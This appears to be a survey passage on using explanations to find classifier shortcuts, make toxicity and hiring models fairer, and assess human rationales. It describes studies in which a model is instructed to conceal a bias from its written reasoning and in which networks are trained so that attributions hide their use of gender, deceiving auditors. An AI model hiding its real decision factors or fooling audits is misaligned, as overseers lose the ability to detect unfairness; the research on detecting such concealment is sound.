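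A cautious rating also doesn't show that people detected a defect. People who saw influence functions gave both the normal and the defective model a 3, so they may not have noticed anything wrong with the defective one. People who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the normal model a median of 4 and the defective one a median of 3, which is weak evidence that some of them saw a problem. The significance tests don't confirm this, because they compare different explanations of the same model, not the two models.

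The only median below 3 came from people who were warned about possible shortcuts and saw TCAV. Their median was 2 for the defective model, but only 3 for the normal one. The gap between the models was one point with or without the warning, so the warning may have lowered confidence in both models without helping people tell them apart, though medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

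People may also see a shortcut and not mind it. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) asked 59 people to rate a simulated AI system that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. Each decision came with five other pictures that the system treated as similar to the original. If all five had the same background as the original, that implied the system was using the background. An instruction video had warned participants that too much similarity raises doubts about whether a system can handle new images.

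The average rating was 55.0 out of 100 when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, not a significant difference. Only 5 of the 59 people clearly preferred varied backgrounds, while 14 preferred identical ones. Participants did care about relevant features, giving an average rating of 60.1 when the person's distance from the tracks stayed the same and 48.5 when it varied. They were asked to rate how well the system did its job, and might have done better if asked to look for flaws.

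### Differences that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations can contain evidence of an unknown shortcut even if people fail to see it. They replaced the human judge with a classifier. For each planted cue (a square, a stripe or random noise), they trained 100 defective and 100 normal image models. They trained the classifier to tell the two kinds apart using explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each. The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on this test, and a score of 50% means the explanations gave it no useful information.

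Overall accuracy was 71–89% on pictures of simple flat shapes and 57–100% on pictures of three-dimensional ones, depending on the cue and the kind of explanation. The most surprising results came from images without the cue, in classes it had never accompanied. Given attribution maps of these images, the judge still reached 59–69% accuracy on the flat shapes and 98–100% on the three-dimensional ones. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in the maps of the three-dimensional shapes that would help a person.

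They also criticise the similarity scores that Adebayo and colleagues used. When they replaced the attribution maps in a toy example with pure noise, the known-cue score was still 0.965 and the unknown-cue score 0.996. Such scores mean little unless researchers also report the score for noise. The trained judge scored 51% on the same noise, as it should.

This is a fair criticism of the scores, but the experiment doesn't show that explanations can reveal an unknown shortcut in practice. The judge learned from 70 models that relied on the same cue, with labels marking the defective ones. A developer with one suspicious model would not have such a collection. A harder test would train the judge on models that use a square and test it on models that use a stripe. The results are also consistent with the user study, since a difference that only a trained classifier can detect would not have helped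 the participants.

### Planted words in text

The evidence for attributions is more encouraging in text, at least when the shortcut is in the text someone is examining. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added made-up words to copies of film reviews and Wikipedia comments. In the simplest version, one made-up word determined the label. In another, the word counted only if a second made-up word was also present. In a third, the order of two made-up words determined the label.

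Models trained on these data were at least 99.7% accurate on test texts where only the planted words predicted the label. Models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time on the same texts, so nothing else in them helped predict the label. The researchers could then treat the planted words as the correct explanation. They measured precision, the share of the top-ranked words that were planted. They used the top word for one-word shortcuts and the top two for the others. The table gives the range over three datasets. An LSTM is an older kind of recurrent network.

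| Model and attribution | One word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, size of gradient | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| BERT, gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| LSTM, size of gradient | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| LSTM, gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |

The size of the gradient was close to perfect for BERT and poor for most of the LSTMs, while gradient × input did much better on the LSTMs. Small technical choices also had large effects. A word's gradient is a vector, or list of numbers, and the table uses its Euclidean length. Averaging the numbers instead lowered BERT's precision to 0.34–0.46, probably because positive and negative entries cancel. For example, the gradient (3, −3) has a length of 4.2 but an average of 0.

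A developer looking for an unknown shortcut therefore can't assume that a method that worked elsewhere will work on a new model. Following Bastings and colleagues, the developer can choose a method by planting a shortcut in a copy of the training data, training the same kind of model on it, and seeing which attribution method finds the shortcut. But a method that scores well may still not help people discover a shortcut they didn't suspect. Every text in the tests contained the planted shortcut, and a made-up word is more conspicuous than an ordinary one such as "romantic". Highlighting two words also doesn't show a reader that their order matters.

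### Letting language models propose shortcuts

A program can test far more candidate shortcuts than a person can think of. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped attribution maps automatically and found source tags that nobody had noticed, but someone still had to interpret the groups. Several newer systems also use language models to name the candidates.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) give a language model unlabelled training texts and ask for patterns that are not logically needed for the task. The model writes each pattern as a rule that a program can run, such as whether a sentence contains a negation. UNMASK keeps only the rules that predict a label in both of two separate parts of the data. It then has a language model edit texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and checks whether the classifier's prediction shifts.

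For sentence pairs from MNLI, ten rules passed the statistical test, but the edits confirmed that BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six. One rule, "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, was strongly associated with a label, but neither model used it. On film reviews, the system found many words that predicted the label but confirmed none of the 13 rules it could test, which suggests that it does not readily raise false alarms.

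The confirmed rules included the sentence-pair shortcuts of word overlap and negation. On a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, the rules covered six of the eight social groups that people had annotated, missing only "male" and "female". A simple count of the most predictive words found none of the eight, because the top ten were all insults. However, researchers documented the sentence-pair shortcuts years ago, and the language model may have learned about them from its training data. UNMASK also misses any shortcut that its rules can't express, such as a writing style.

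In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) look for hidden influences on language models that decide on job applications, loans and university admissions. Another language model reads 30 applications, without the decisions, and suggests attributes that might matter. Their system then writes two versions of each application that differ in one attribute, and counts how often only the first is approved and how often only the second is. If the attribute has no effect, the two counts should be about equal. Finally, the system discards attributes that appear in the deciding model's stated reasons.

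To test the system, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain attributes. In 40 cases they also told it to hide this in its written reasoning, and the system detected 34 (85%). It missed the other six because it mistook related words in ordinary financial reasoning for an admission of the bias. In another 40 cases the model stated the bias openly, and the system correctly reported none of these as hidden. On unmodified models, the system found some influences that earlier manual studies had not covered. For example, two models' loan approval rates were 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points higher when the application had a formal tone. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the system never tests a bias that its language model fails to propose.

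Explanations can supply candidate shortcuts instead. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained classifiers on data in which, for example, every clip of applause also contained laughter. An attribution method finds the moments in each clip that most influenced the classifier, six audio models describe those moments, and a language model lists what recurs across 30 clips. The system keeps a description only if at least three of the six audio models support it.

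Recall dropped significantly without the cue for four of the five classifiers, confirming that they had learned the planted shortcut. The system clearly identified three of the shortcuts: laughter for applause, male speech for cars, and speech for liquids. For birds, where the shortcut was wind, it produced only "continuous sound". The fifth classifier had not learned to use a ticking clock to recognise dogs, and the system correctly left clocks out of its output. But its lists contained errors, such as "explosion" for applause and "sneezing" for a small dog, so a person still has to check them. The task was easier than finding a rare hospital tag, because every training clip of the affected class contained the cue.

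*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) presents SAIA, an agent that looks for the cues an image model relies on. SAIA proposes a cue, generates or edits pictures with and without it, and measures how the model's score changes. If the results don't fit, it tries another explanation. Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models, each built to depend on a particular cue, such as a beach behind a bird. Its descriptions predicted the models' behaviour better than those of three simpler systems. When another language model compared descriptions with the true cue, it chose SAIA's about 60% of the time, a fairly small advantage over the alternatives.

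SAIA did worse on cues that go against common associations, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly when a man wears the apron. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent's expectations limit what it tries. This is a serious weakness for finding unsuspected shortcuts, although language models newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they used, may do better.

They also built ten models with two cues each. SAIA found both cues in four of the five models that needed both at once, but in only one of the five where either cue was enough, probably because it stopped searching after the first. A developer who repairs one shortcut should therefore run the search again on the repaired model.

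## Does explanation-based training make classifiers fairer?

Hate-speech classifiers often flag harmless text because it names a social group. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin and colleagues, 2020) describes a BERT classifier that flagged a New York Times sentence that only reported on ethnic hatred among Africans. Hate speech is rare in ordinary text, so researchers collect training examples from sites where it is common. On those sites, words such as "Muslim" and "gay" appear so often in attacks that classifiers can use them as shortcuts for predicting the label.

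This shortcut is easier to deal with than most because developers already suspect it and can list the words involved. It is harder to tell whether a classifier treats people more fairly once it stops relying on those words.

### Early penalties on group names

In *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (Liu and Avci, 2019), a toxicity classifier gave "I am gay" a 91.5% probability of being toxic and "I am straight" 8.5%. To fix this, they penalised integrated gradients. This attribution method averages the gradient along a straight path from an uninformative input to the real one, then multiplies the average by the distance between them. Unlike the plain gradient, it detects the shortcut in tanh(10·x2), because the curve rises by almost exactly 1 between x2 = 0 and x2 = 1.

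Their loss is

L = L_task + λ Σᵢ aᵢ²

where aᵢ is the attribution of word i and the sum covers only words that name a group. After training, the two sentences had toxicity probabilities of 14.1% and 14.4%. F1 on Wikipedia comments rose from 0.728 to 0.752, whereas replacing every group name with the same placeholder lowered it to 0.607. The penalty increased training time from one minute to 30.

Liu and Avci then filled templates such as "Being ___ is wonderful" with different group names. For each group, they measured how far its false positive rate was from the overall rate, and added up the differences. The total fell from 2.77 to 0.01, and the total for false negatives fell from 3.51 to 0.11. But on real comments that named a group, F1 rose only from 0.692 to 0.697, and false positives fell from 1.1% to 0.8% of the comments. Templates are an easy test because only the group name varies,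 so any classifier that ignores the name scores zero on both totals, as the placeholder method did. Liu and Avci also acknowledge that their classifier gives less weight to group names even when someone uses one as an insult.

Kennedy and colleagues tried to avoid that problem with a different attribution method. They occluded the group name and averaged the effect over many versions of the sentence in which a language model had rewritten the nearby words. This estimates how much "Muslim" contributes regardless of context. Penalizing that contribution still allows the classifier to learn that "Muslim" is hateful in combination with particular words.

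They trained BERT on posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech, and on sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. To count false alarms, they collected New York Times articles that name social groups and assumed that none contained hate speech. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Training | F1, Gab | Accuracy on news, trained on Gab | F1, Stormfront | Accuracy on news, trained on Stormfront |
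|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 67.9 | 77.8% | 55.4 | 92.3% |
| Group names deleted | 63.4 | 89.8% | 54.6 | 92.5% |
| Penalty on plain occlusion | 64.1 | 89.4% | 53.8 | 95.4% |
| Penalty averaged over contexts, weak | 69.5 | 83.2% | 55.6 | 93.9% |
| Penalty averaged over contexts, strong | 66.7 | 90.1% | 55.0 | 95.4% |

On the Gab data, the strong penalty prevented as many false alarms as deleting the group names and lowered F1 less. But the differences in F1 are about as large as the usual variation between runs, so the reduction in false alarms is the firmer result. A classifier that never flagged anything would score 100% on the news articles, and that test doesn't compare error rates between groups.

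### Two measures of unfairness

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, measure unfairness in two ways. Group disparity compares error rates:

D = Σ_g |m_g − m̄|

Here m_g is the accuracy, false positive rate or false negative rate on comments about group g, and m̄ is the average of m_g over the groups. If a classifier wrongly flags 12% of harmless comments about black people and 8% of those about white people, the average is 10% and the disparity D is 2 + 2 = 4 percentage points. When there are two groups, D equals the gap between them. Religion has three groups, so D adds up three differences and tends to be larger than it is for race or gender.

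Individual unfairness looks at one comment at a time:

U(x) = |p(x) − average of p(x′)|

where p is the probability of the label that the model predicted for the original comment, and each x′ is a copy that names a different group. Suppose a model gives a comment about Muslims a 70% probability of being toxic. With "Christians" in place of "Muslims" the probability is 50%, and with "Jews" it is 64%. The average of the two copies is 57%, so individual unfairness is 13 points. Opposite changes can cancel in this formula. If the copies scored 90% and 50%, U would be zero even though each swap moved the output by 20 points.

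A classifier can be fair by one measure and unfair by the other. Suppose it flags every comment that contains a swear word and no others. It ignores group names, so its individual unfairness is zero. But if 15% of the harmless comments about one group contain swear words and 5% of those about another do, its false positive disparity is 10 points.

Something similar happened when Wang and colleagues trained BERT with counterfactual data augmentation, which adds copies of the training comments with the group swapped. These are the results for race, with unfairness in percentage points.

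| Measure | Ordinary training | Counterfactual augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.4% | 76.8% |
| Individual unfairness | 3.17 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy disparity | 2.05 | 2.35 |
| False positive disparity | 0.50 | 5.88 |
| False negative disparity | 10.04 | 18.45 |

After this training, swapping the group named in a comment hardly changed the model's output, but the gaps in error rates between groups grew. The comments about black and white people presumably differed in other ways too, and the ordinary model's use of group names may have partly offset those differences. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since the same method reduced individual unfairness and all three disparities for religion. Because the measures can disagree, a claim that a training method "reduces bias" means little unless the researchers say which measure they used.

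### Identifying biased predictions

Wang and colleagues tested whether attributions can be used to identify biased predictions, choose the fairest of several models, and train a fairer model. From two datasets of online comments labelled for toxicity, Civil Comments and Jigsaw, they selected comments that mention race (black or white), gender (female or male) or religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). They excluded comments with slurs, since a slur is legitimate evidence of toxicity. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on the comments, and prompted three language models, Llama 3.2 (3B) and Qwen3 (4B and 8B), to classify each comment as toxic or not.

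They tested 16 variants of attribution, including attention weights, gradients, occlusion and SHAP. For each prediction, they measured how much the model relied on the group by the largest attribution, positive or negative, of any group word. They then correlated this reliance with individual unfairness. The table shows some of the results for race in Civil Comments.

| Attribution | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
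|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring the sign | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention weights | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Gradient, average of the vector | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The best methods identified biased predictions, much better for BERT than for the language model. Taking the length of a word's gradient worked far better than averaging the gradient's entries, as it had when Bastings and colleagues planted made-up words. Faithfulness was a poor guide for choosing a method. For BERT, DecompX scored best on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but its correlation with individual unfairness was only 0.40.

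The high correlations for occlusion are expected because occlusion involves masking the group word, and measuring individual unfairness involves replacing it. A developer who has a list of group words can measure individual unfairness directly by swapping the words and running the model again. Attributions are more useful when the list is incomplete. When Wang and colleagues calculated reliance on gender from five pronouns instead of the full list of 222 words per gender, the correlations barely changed.

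Annotators saw explanations of 48 predictions and rated how much each prediction seemed to depend on racial bias. Their ratings correlated with individual unfairness at 0.43 when they saw unsigned occlusion scores and at 0.34 when they saw signed ones. They found the gradient multiplied by the input easiest to interpret, but with it the correlation was only 0.12. These figures are rough because there were only six annotators.

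Language models were worse at detecting unfair predictions. Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B whether stereotypes or biases about race had influenced its own predictions. The 86 predictions it flagged, out of 4,000, were less unfair than the rest, with an average individual unfairness of 0.07 points compared with 2.59. A much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, flagged 399 of the same 4,000 predictions, which averaged 4.42 points compared with 2.35 for the rest. Flagging the half of the predictions with the largest gradients on group words worked far better. The flagged half averaged 5.02 points and the other half 0.09.

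Asking the models to list the words that mattered most helped Qwen3-4B somewhat. Predictions for which it named a group word among its five choices averaged 3.55 points, compared with 1.49 for the others. The comparison is slightly unfair to the judges, since asking about stereotypes isn't quite the same as asking whether a swap would change the probability. Both judges are also much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

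### Choosing a model and training a fairer one

Attributions failed when Wang and colleagues used them to choose the fairest model from a set of candidates. The candidates were either an ordinary BERT or RoBERTa and six versions of it trained to reduce bias, or one language model with four different prompts. The researchers ranked the candidates by their average reliance on group words in the validation data, then compared this ranking with individual unfairness on the test set. Some attribution methods did well for one type of bias, but none consistently matched measuring individual unfairness directly on the validation data. For the language models, that direct measurement ranked the candidates perfectly.

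This is probably because methods for reducing bias also change the attributions, so the same score may mean different things in two models. Comparing one model's predictions before and after swapping the words avoids this problem and usually takes less computation, so there is little reason to use attributions for this purpose.

Wang and colleagues added the model's average reliance on group words, weighted by α, to the training loss. About nine attribution variants were suitable for this, since the others are too hard to differentiate through or require too much computation.

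They tried values of α between 0.01 and 100 for most methods, and chose the value that gave the highest harmonic mean of accuracy and fairness (100 minus the unfairness score) on validation data.

The penalties reduced false negative disparity for race, gender and religion. They also reduced accuracy disparity for gender and individual unfairness for race, usually with little loss of accuracy. Attention weights and the gradient multiplied by the input gave the best balance overall. For race, the penalty based on integrated gradients reduced false negative disparity from 8.9 to 2.1 points and individual unfairness from 3.6 to 3.0, but raised false positive disparity from 1.0 to 3.3 and accuracy disparity from 1.6 to 3.3.

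The results for group disparity need caution for two reasons. First, when Wang and colleagues ranked models by their disparities on validation data, the ranking predicted disparities on the test data no better than chance, so many of the differences may be noise. The reduction in false negative disparity is harder to dismiss, because it appeared across models and on both datasets. Second, none of their comparison methods penalises attributions on random words, and earlier experiments with random rationales showed that such penalties can change a model's behaviour whatever words they target.

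Counterfactual augmentation also reduced individual unfairness for race more than the penalties on gradient × input did, to 0.55 points compared with 1.47 for the better of the two penalties. Using augmentation and a penalty together reduced it to 0.001. Wang and colleagues report only individual unfairness for these combinations, and a classifier that ignored its input would score zero on that measure.

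A penalty could also hide bias from later checks. Wang and colleagues trained BERT with penalties, then retested whether attributions could identify its biased predictions. Occlusion and most methods based on gradient length still could. Attention weights became much less useful, especially when the penalty had acted on attention. An auditor should therefore not rely on the attribution method that the penalty targeted.

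### When attributions fall and unfairness remains

Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, used nearly the same kind of penalty to deceive auditors. They took networks trained on tables of personal data, such as census and credit records, and trained them further with the loss

L′ = L + (α/n) Σᵢ |∂L/∂xᵢⱼ|

where xᵢⱼ is the value of a sensitive feature j, such as gender, for person i. The penalty flattens the loss with respect to that feature for each of the n people in the training data.

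The training worked on all six attribution methods that Dimanov and colleagues tried, including LIME and SHAP, which it did not target. On the census data, SHAP ranked gender among the five most important features for about 3,800 people before the training and for almost nobody afterwards. Test accuracy fell by 2.7 points. They also calculated six standard measures of group fairness for ten combinations of dataset and sensitive feature. Some measures improved and others got worse, with no consistent pattern.

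One explanation is that other features reveal the sensitive one, as "husband" and "wife" in a marital status column reveal gender. The other is that a network can have flat gradients for both men and women but still give them different outputs, as with tanh(10·x2). Dimanov and colleagues found some evidence for this. Their modified networks were more accurate than networks trained with the sensitive feature held constant, so the modified networks were probably still using it.

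Even a truthful attribution of zero does not rule out unfairness. Dimanov and colleagues illustrate this with five people and a model that ignores age, so the attribution for age is zero. If the model were deciding on loans, it would approve two older applicants who deserve one and reject two who don't, but it would also reject the only young applicant, who deserves one. Its approval rate among deserving applicants would be 100% for the older ones and 0% for the young.

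Wang and colleagues think their results were better because they chose α for fairness. Dimanov and colleagues had looked for a value that lowered the attribution while keeping the predictions similar, which suits an attack. Suppose a weak penalty gives 80% accuracy and a disparity of 10 points, and a strong one gives 79% and 4 points. Choosing by accuracy favours the weak penalty, but the strong one has the higher harmonic mean of accuracy and fairness (86.7 against 84.7, taking fairness as 100 minus the disparity).

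Tuning is a plausible explanation for the difference, but nobody has isolated its effect, and the two studies also differ in their data, models and penalties. If tuning is the explanation, much of the improvement comes from measuring fairness directly. A low attribution would still not be evidence that a model is fair.

### Why removing a cue can hurt a group

*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that completely removing an unwanted cue can make a model worse for some people, even if the cue contains no information that the other features lack.

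In their example, the correct output is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The only training example has z = (1, 0, 0), s = 1 and y = 2. Many sets of weights fit it, and training picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. Without s, training puts a weight of 2 on z₁. When s is included, training puts a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, so the model predicts 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃.

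The table shows what happens to two people whose features differ from the training example.

| Person | Correct output | Prediction with s | Prediction without s |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = (1, 1, 0) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| z = (1, 0, 1) | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Removing s helps the second person and harms the first. The training data contain nothing about z₂ or z₃, so the model cannot learn their effects from the data. Using s happens to give a good estimate of z₂'s effect and a bad estimate of z₃'s. Khani and Liang prove that balancing the data so that s no longer predicts y does not guarantee that removing s will help. They also show that removing one spurious feature can increase the weight on another. For example, if two spurious features both equal 1 in the training example, the model gives z₁ and each of them a weight of 2/3. Removing one raises the other's weight to 1.

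Their experiments on real data fit the theory. They trained a network on 1,000 photographs of celebrities to predict whether someone was wearing lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. Removing the earrings feature lowered overall accuracy from 83.5% to 82.5%. Accuracy rose from 33.3% to 59.1% for people wearing earrings but no lipstick, and fell from 95.0% to 84.1% for people wearing both.

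Researchers replaced 17 group names with a placeholder and trained a toxic-comment classifier on 500 comments. The largest gap in accuracy between groups fell from 70.1 to 28.4 points on toxic comments and from 20.5 to 1.8 points on harmless ones. By these measures, the classifier became much fairer. But among comments containing "gay", it wrongly flagged fewer harmless ones (accuracy rose by 19 points) and missed many more toxic ones (accuracy fell by 40 points).

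Part of that 40-point fall may reflect biased labels, since annotators had marked a comment saying only that a user "is gay" as toxic. The training set was also tiny, and in a similar experiment on digits the harm shrank as Khani and Liang added data. They recovered some of the lost accuracy with unlabelled examples. They used a model that sees the spurious feature to label these examples, then trained a second model on those labels without the feature. On the celebrity photographs, this raised overall accuracy to 83.2% and kept accuracy at 58.7% for people with earrings and no lipstick.

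### Fairness and plausible explanations

If bias came mainly from models relying on the wrong words, those with more plausible explanations should also be fairer. Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023), in *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, tested this with RoBERTa on biographies from five medical professions and on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They compared five methods meant to improve fairness with three that make the model select a few words or paragraphs and predict only from those.

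Fairness and agreement with human rationales did not reliably improve together. On the court cases, the best selection method raised recall of the rationale paragraphs from 48.8% to 57.1%, but the F1 gap between cases against Eastern European states and cases against other states rose from 0.2 to 0.6 points. On the biographies, the most successful fairness method reduced the gap between men and women from 2.0 to 1.0 points, but recall of the human rationales fell from 52.0% to 49.4%. These gaps are small, and only 100 biographies had human rationales. Brandl and colleagues used the rationales only to evaluate explanations, so they did not test whether training on them helps.

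Their most useful result came from a training set they biased so that every nurse and psychologist was a woman and every surgeon, dentist and physician was a man. An ordinary model trained on it had an F1 of zero for male nurses and 14.8 for female surgeons. Replacing names, titles and pronouns with neutral ones raised these scores to 61.5 and 69.1, far higher than any other method did. But on the original biographies, where gender was a weaker cue, the same replacement widened the gap between men and women from 2.0 to 4.2 points. Removing a sensitive cue is therefore a good repair when the model depends heavily on it, but can widen the gap when it doesn't.

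Penalties on lists of group names also use much less human knowledge than rationales do, because someone lists the words that should not matter but nobody marks what makes a particular comment hateful. HateXplain's human highlights do mark this, and Mathew and colleagues reported less unintended bias against the targeted groups when they trained models on those highlights. The quality of explanations can itself differ between groups, which further complicates such training.

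### Removing race and gender inside a language model

Developers often just tell large language models not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested such instructions on models that decide which job applicants to interview. They gave the models real résumés and changed the names to suggest a different race or gender. In a simple test, four open-weight models had racial gaps of under 2 percentage points in interview rates.

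The gaps grew when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Differences in interview rates reached 12 points, always favouring black over white candidates and women over men. Removing phrases about diversity from the company description made little difference. The effects were also hard to predict. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6–9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned first, but returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10%. None of the written reasons the researchers checked mentioned race or gender.

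Their repair changes the model's internal state and requires no further training. They run the model on invented texts about people of different races and genders, average its internal states for each group, and take the difference as a direction u. (They also rescale the direction, which reduced the damage to some models.) Then they change every internal state h to

h − (h·u − b)u

where b is halfway between the two groups' averages along u. If the averages are 1 and 3, every state gets the value 2 in that direction, whoever the text is about. SHIFT, which removed gender from a classifier of biographies, needed people to judge individual features, whereas this method needs only examples labelled by race and gender. Setting the value to zero, as concept ablation does, left Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

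The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. When the résumés gave no names but mentioned a college, the models favoured candidates from historically black colleges such as Howard or Morehouse over ones from Georgetown or Emory. The edit also removed most of this difference. Since the directions came from separate texts, this reduction suggests that the models were inferring race from the college.

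Editing the models lowered their accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2, 1.1 for the larger Gemma-3 and 3.7 for the smaller one. The method requires access to a model's internals, so Karvonen and Marks could not apply it to the commercial models. Their test compares matched résumés, so it is closer to a measure of individual unfairness than of group disparity. Nobody knows which applicants would have done the job well, so the experiment cannot show whether the edited models make mistakes equally often for each group.

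## Are human rationales a sound target?

Explanation losses and rationale-based data augmentation treat human rationales as correct, but there are three reasons to doubt them. The words people mark may not be enough to determine the label. Different people mark different words. After training, the model's explanations may match human rationales better for texts about some social groups than for texts about others.

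### Are the marked words enough?

Researchers test this by applying the sufficiency score to human rationales. The score is the probability the model gives the correct label on the full text minus the probability it gives that label on the rationale alone. Kamp and colleagues illustrate it with a positive film review whose rationale is "the greatest family-oriented". If the model gave the correct label a probability of 0.80 on the full review and 0.95 on those words alone, the score would be −0.15, meaning that the rest of the review lowered the probability of the correct label. If the probability on the rationale were instead 0.40, the score would be 0.40, meaning that the rationale lacked something the model uses.

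A score near zero can be misleading when the model would give the same answer to an empty text, so *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) compares each rationale with an empty text. Suppose a model gives "no personal attack" a probability of 0.95 on a full comment, 0.93 on the rationale and 0.92 on an empty text. The score is only 0.02 (0.95 − 0.93), but the rationale closes just a third of the gap between the empty text and the full comment. On real comments without attacks, human rationales were barely more informative than an empty text.

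*What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) argues that earlier training methods wrongly treated all rationales, and all the words in them, as equally useful. It uses three datasets: MultiRC (questions about a passage), FEVER (claims to check against Wikipedia) and e-SNLI. The table shows BERT's accuracy on the full text and on the human rationale alone. The last two columns show systems trained on rationales, in which one BERT model learns to pick out the rationale and another predicts the label from it.

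| Dataset | BERT, full text | BERT, human rationale only | Trained on rationales, basic version | Trained on rationales, best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1% | 73.9% | 67.0% | 71.2% |
| FEVER | 90.2% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.5% |
| e-SNLI | 89.7% | 73.9% | 87.8% | 90.1% |

On MultiRC, the rationales clearly help BERT on some examples but hurt it on others. BERT got 26% of the examples wrong when it saw only the rationale, and it had answered 27% of those correctly from the full text. Using the rationale alone therefore turned about 7% of all answers from right to wrong, while it corrected about 13%.

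Human rationales can omit important evidence. One claim in FEVER is that the film company Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. The article mentions an agreement between the two companies, but also states that Legendary has belonged to the Chinese group Wanda since 2016. The human rationale leaves out the sentence about Wanda, which is the best evidence that the claim is false.

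The low figure for e-SNLI is harder to interpret. BERT had never seen isolated fragments in training, so the test may underestimate how much information the marked words contain. When Carton and colleagues also trained BERT on the fragments, accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%, but this is probably an overestimate. The e-SNLI workers followed different highlighting rules for each label, so a model can often guess the label from where the highlights are.

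### Do more sufficient rationales help training?

Carton and colleagues tried leaving out insufficient rationales, which should help if they were the main problem. They applied the rationale part of the loss only to examples where the model could predict the label from the human rationale. Adding this rule to their best systems lowered accuracy from 71.2% to 71.0% on MultiRC, from 91.5% to 90.6% on FEVER and from 90.1% to 88.8% on e-SNLI. They suggest the rule may have left too few rationales to learn from.

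The changes that did help made the system less likely to hide useful words. They included penalizing a missed rationale word more than an unnecessary one, selecting whole sentences, and tagging the selected words instead of hiding the others. These results come from the best of up to 72 versions per dataset, which may exaggerate the gains, and the gain on e-SNLI was not statistically significant. But a separate test also suggests that omitting rationale words is worse than adding irrelevant ones. On MultiRC, deleting about 40% of the rationale words removed their whole advantage over the full text, while adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm.

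Kamp and colleagues tested the idea more widely, with four small language models and 14 versions of six datasets. They guided each model's last-layer attention towards the rationales, which improved average F1 in only six to eight of the 14 versions, depending on the model. BERT's best result was in recognising arguments on unfamiliar topics, where F1 rose from 0.69 to about 0.79. Pythia, a model of similar size, got slightly worse on the same task.

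Sufficiency did not reliably predict where guidance would help. For BERT, guidance tended to help more on datasets with more sufficient rationales, but the correlation (−0.49 across only six datasets) was not significant (p = 0.33). For the other models, the relationship was weak or absent.

For individual texts, the pattern seemed to reverse. Models were more often right on texts with high scores, where the rationale was least sufficient. This follows partly from the formula. With two labels, a score can exceed 0.5 only if p(x) does, which means the model's answer is correct. A score below −0.5 likewise requires a wrong answer. So this result is weak evidence about which rationales are worth training on.

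The score depends on the model as well as the rationale. Suppose a classifier relies on a planted word outside the rationale and gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on the full review but 0.55 on the rationale alone. The difference, a score of 0.44, makes the rationale look insufficient, even if any reader could label the review from it. Kamp and colleagues point out that shortcuts can produce high scores in this way. Discarding rationales with high scores could therefore remove the ones most needed to correct the model.

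### People mark different words

*Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023) collected rationales from 744 crowd workers in six groups, combining two age ranges (under 36 and over 37) with three ethnicities (black, Latino and white). The texts came from DynaSent (customer reviews), SST-2 (film reviews) and CoS-E (common-sense questions). The workers justified labels they had chosen themselves, whereas in most rationale datasets people justify a label someone else has chosen. The researchers compared rationales only where all six groups had chosen the same label, which left 152 to 209 texts per dataset.

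The groups still marked different words. In the sentiment datasets, younger black workers agreed least with the others. But each text had only one worker from each group, so a difference on any one text may reflect the two individuals rather than their groups.

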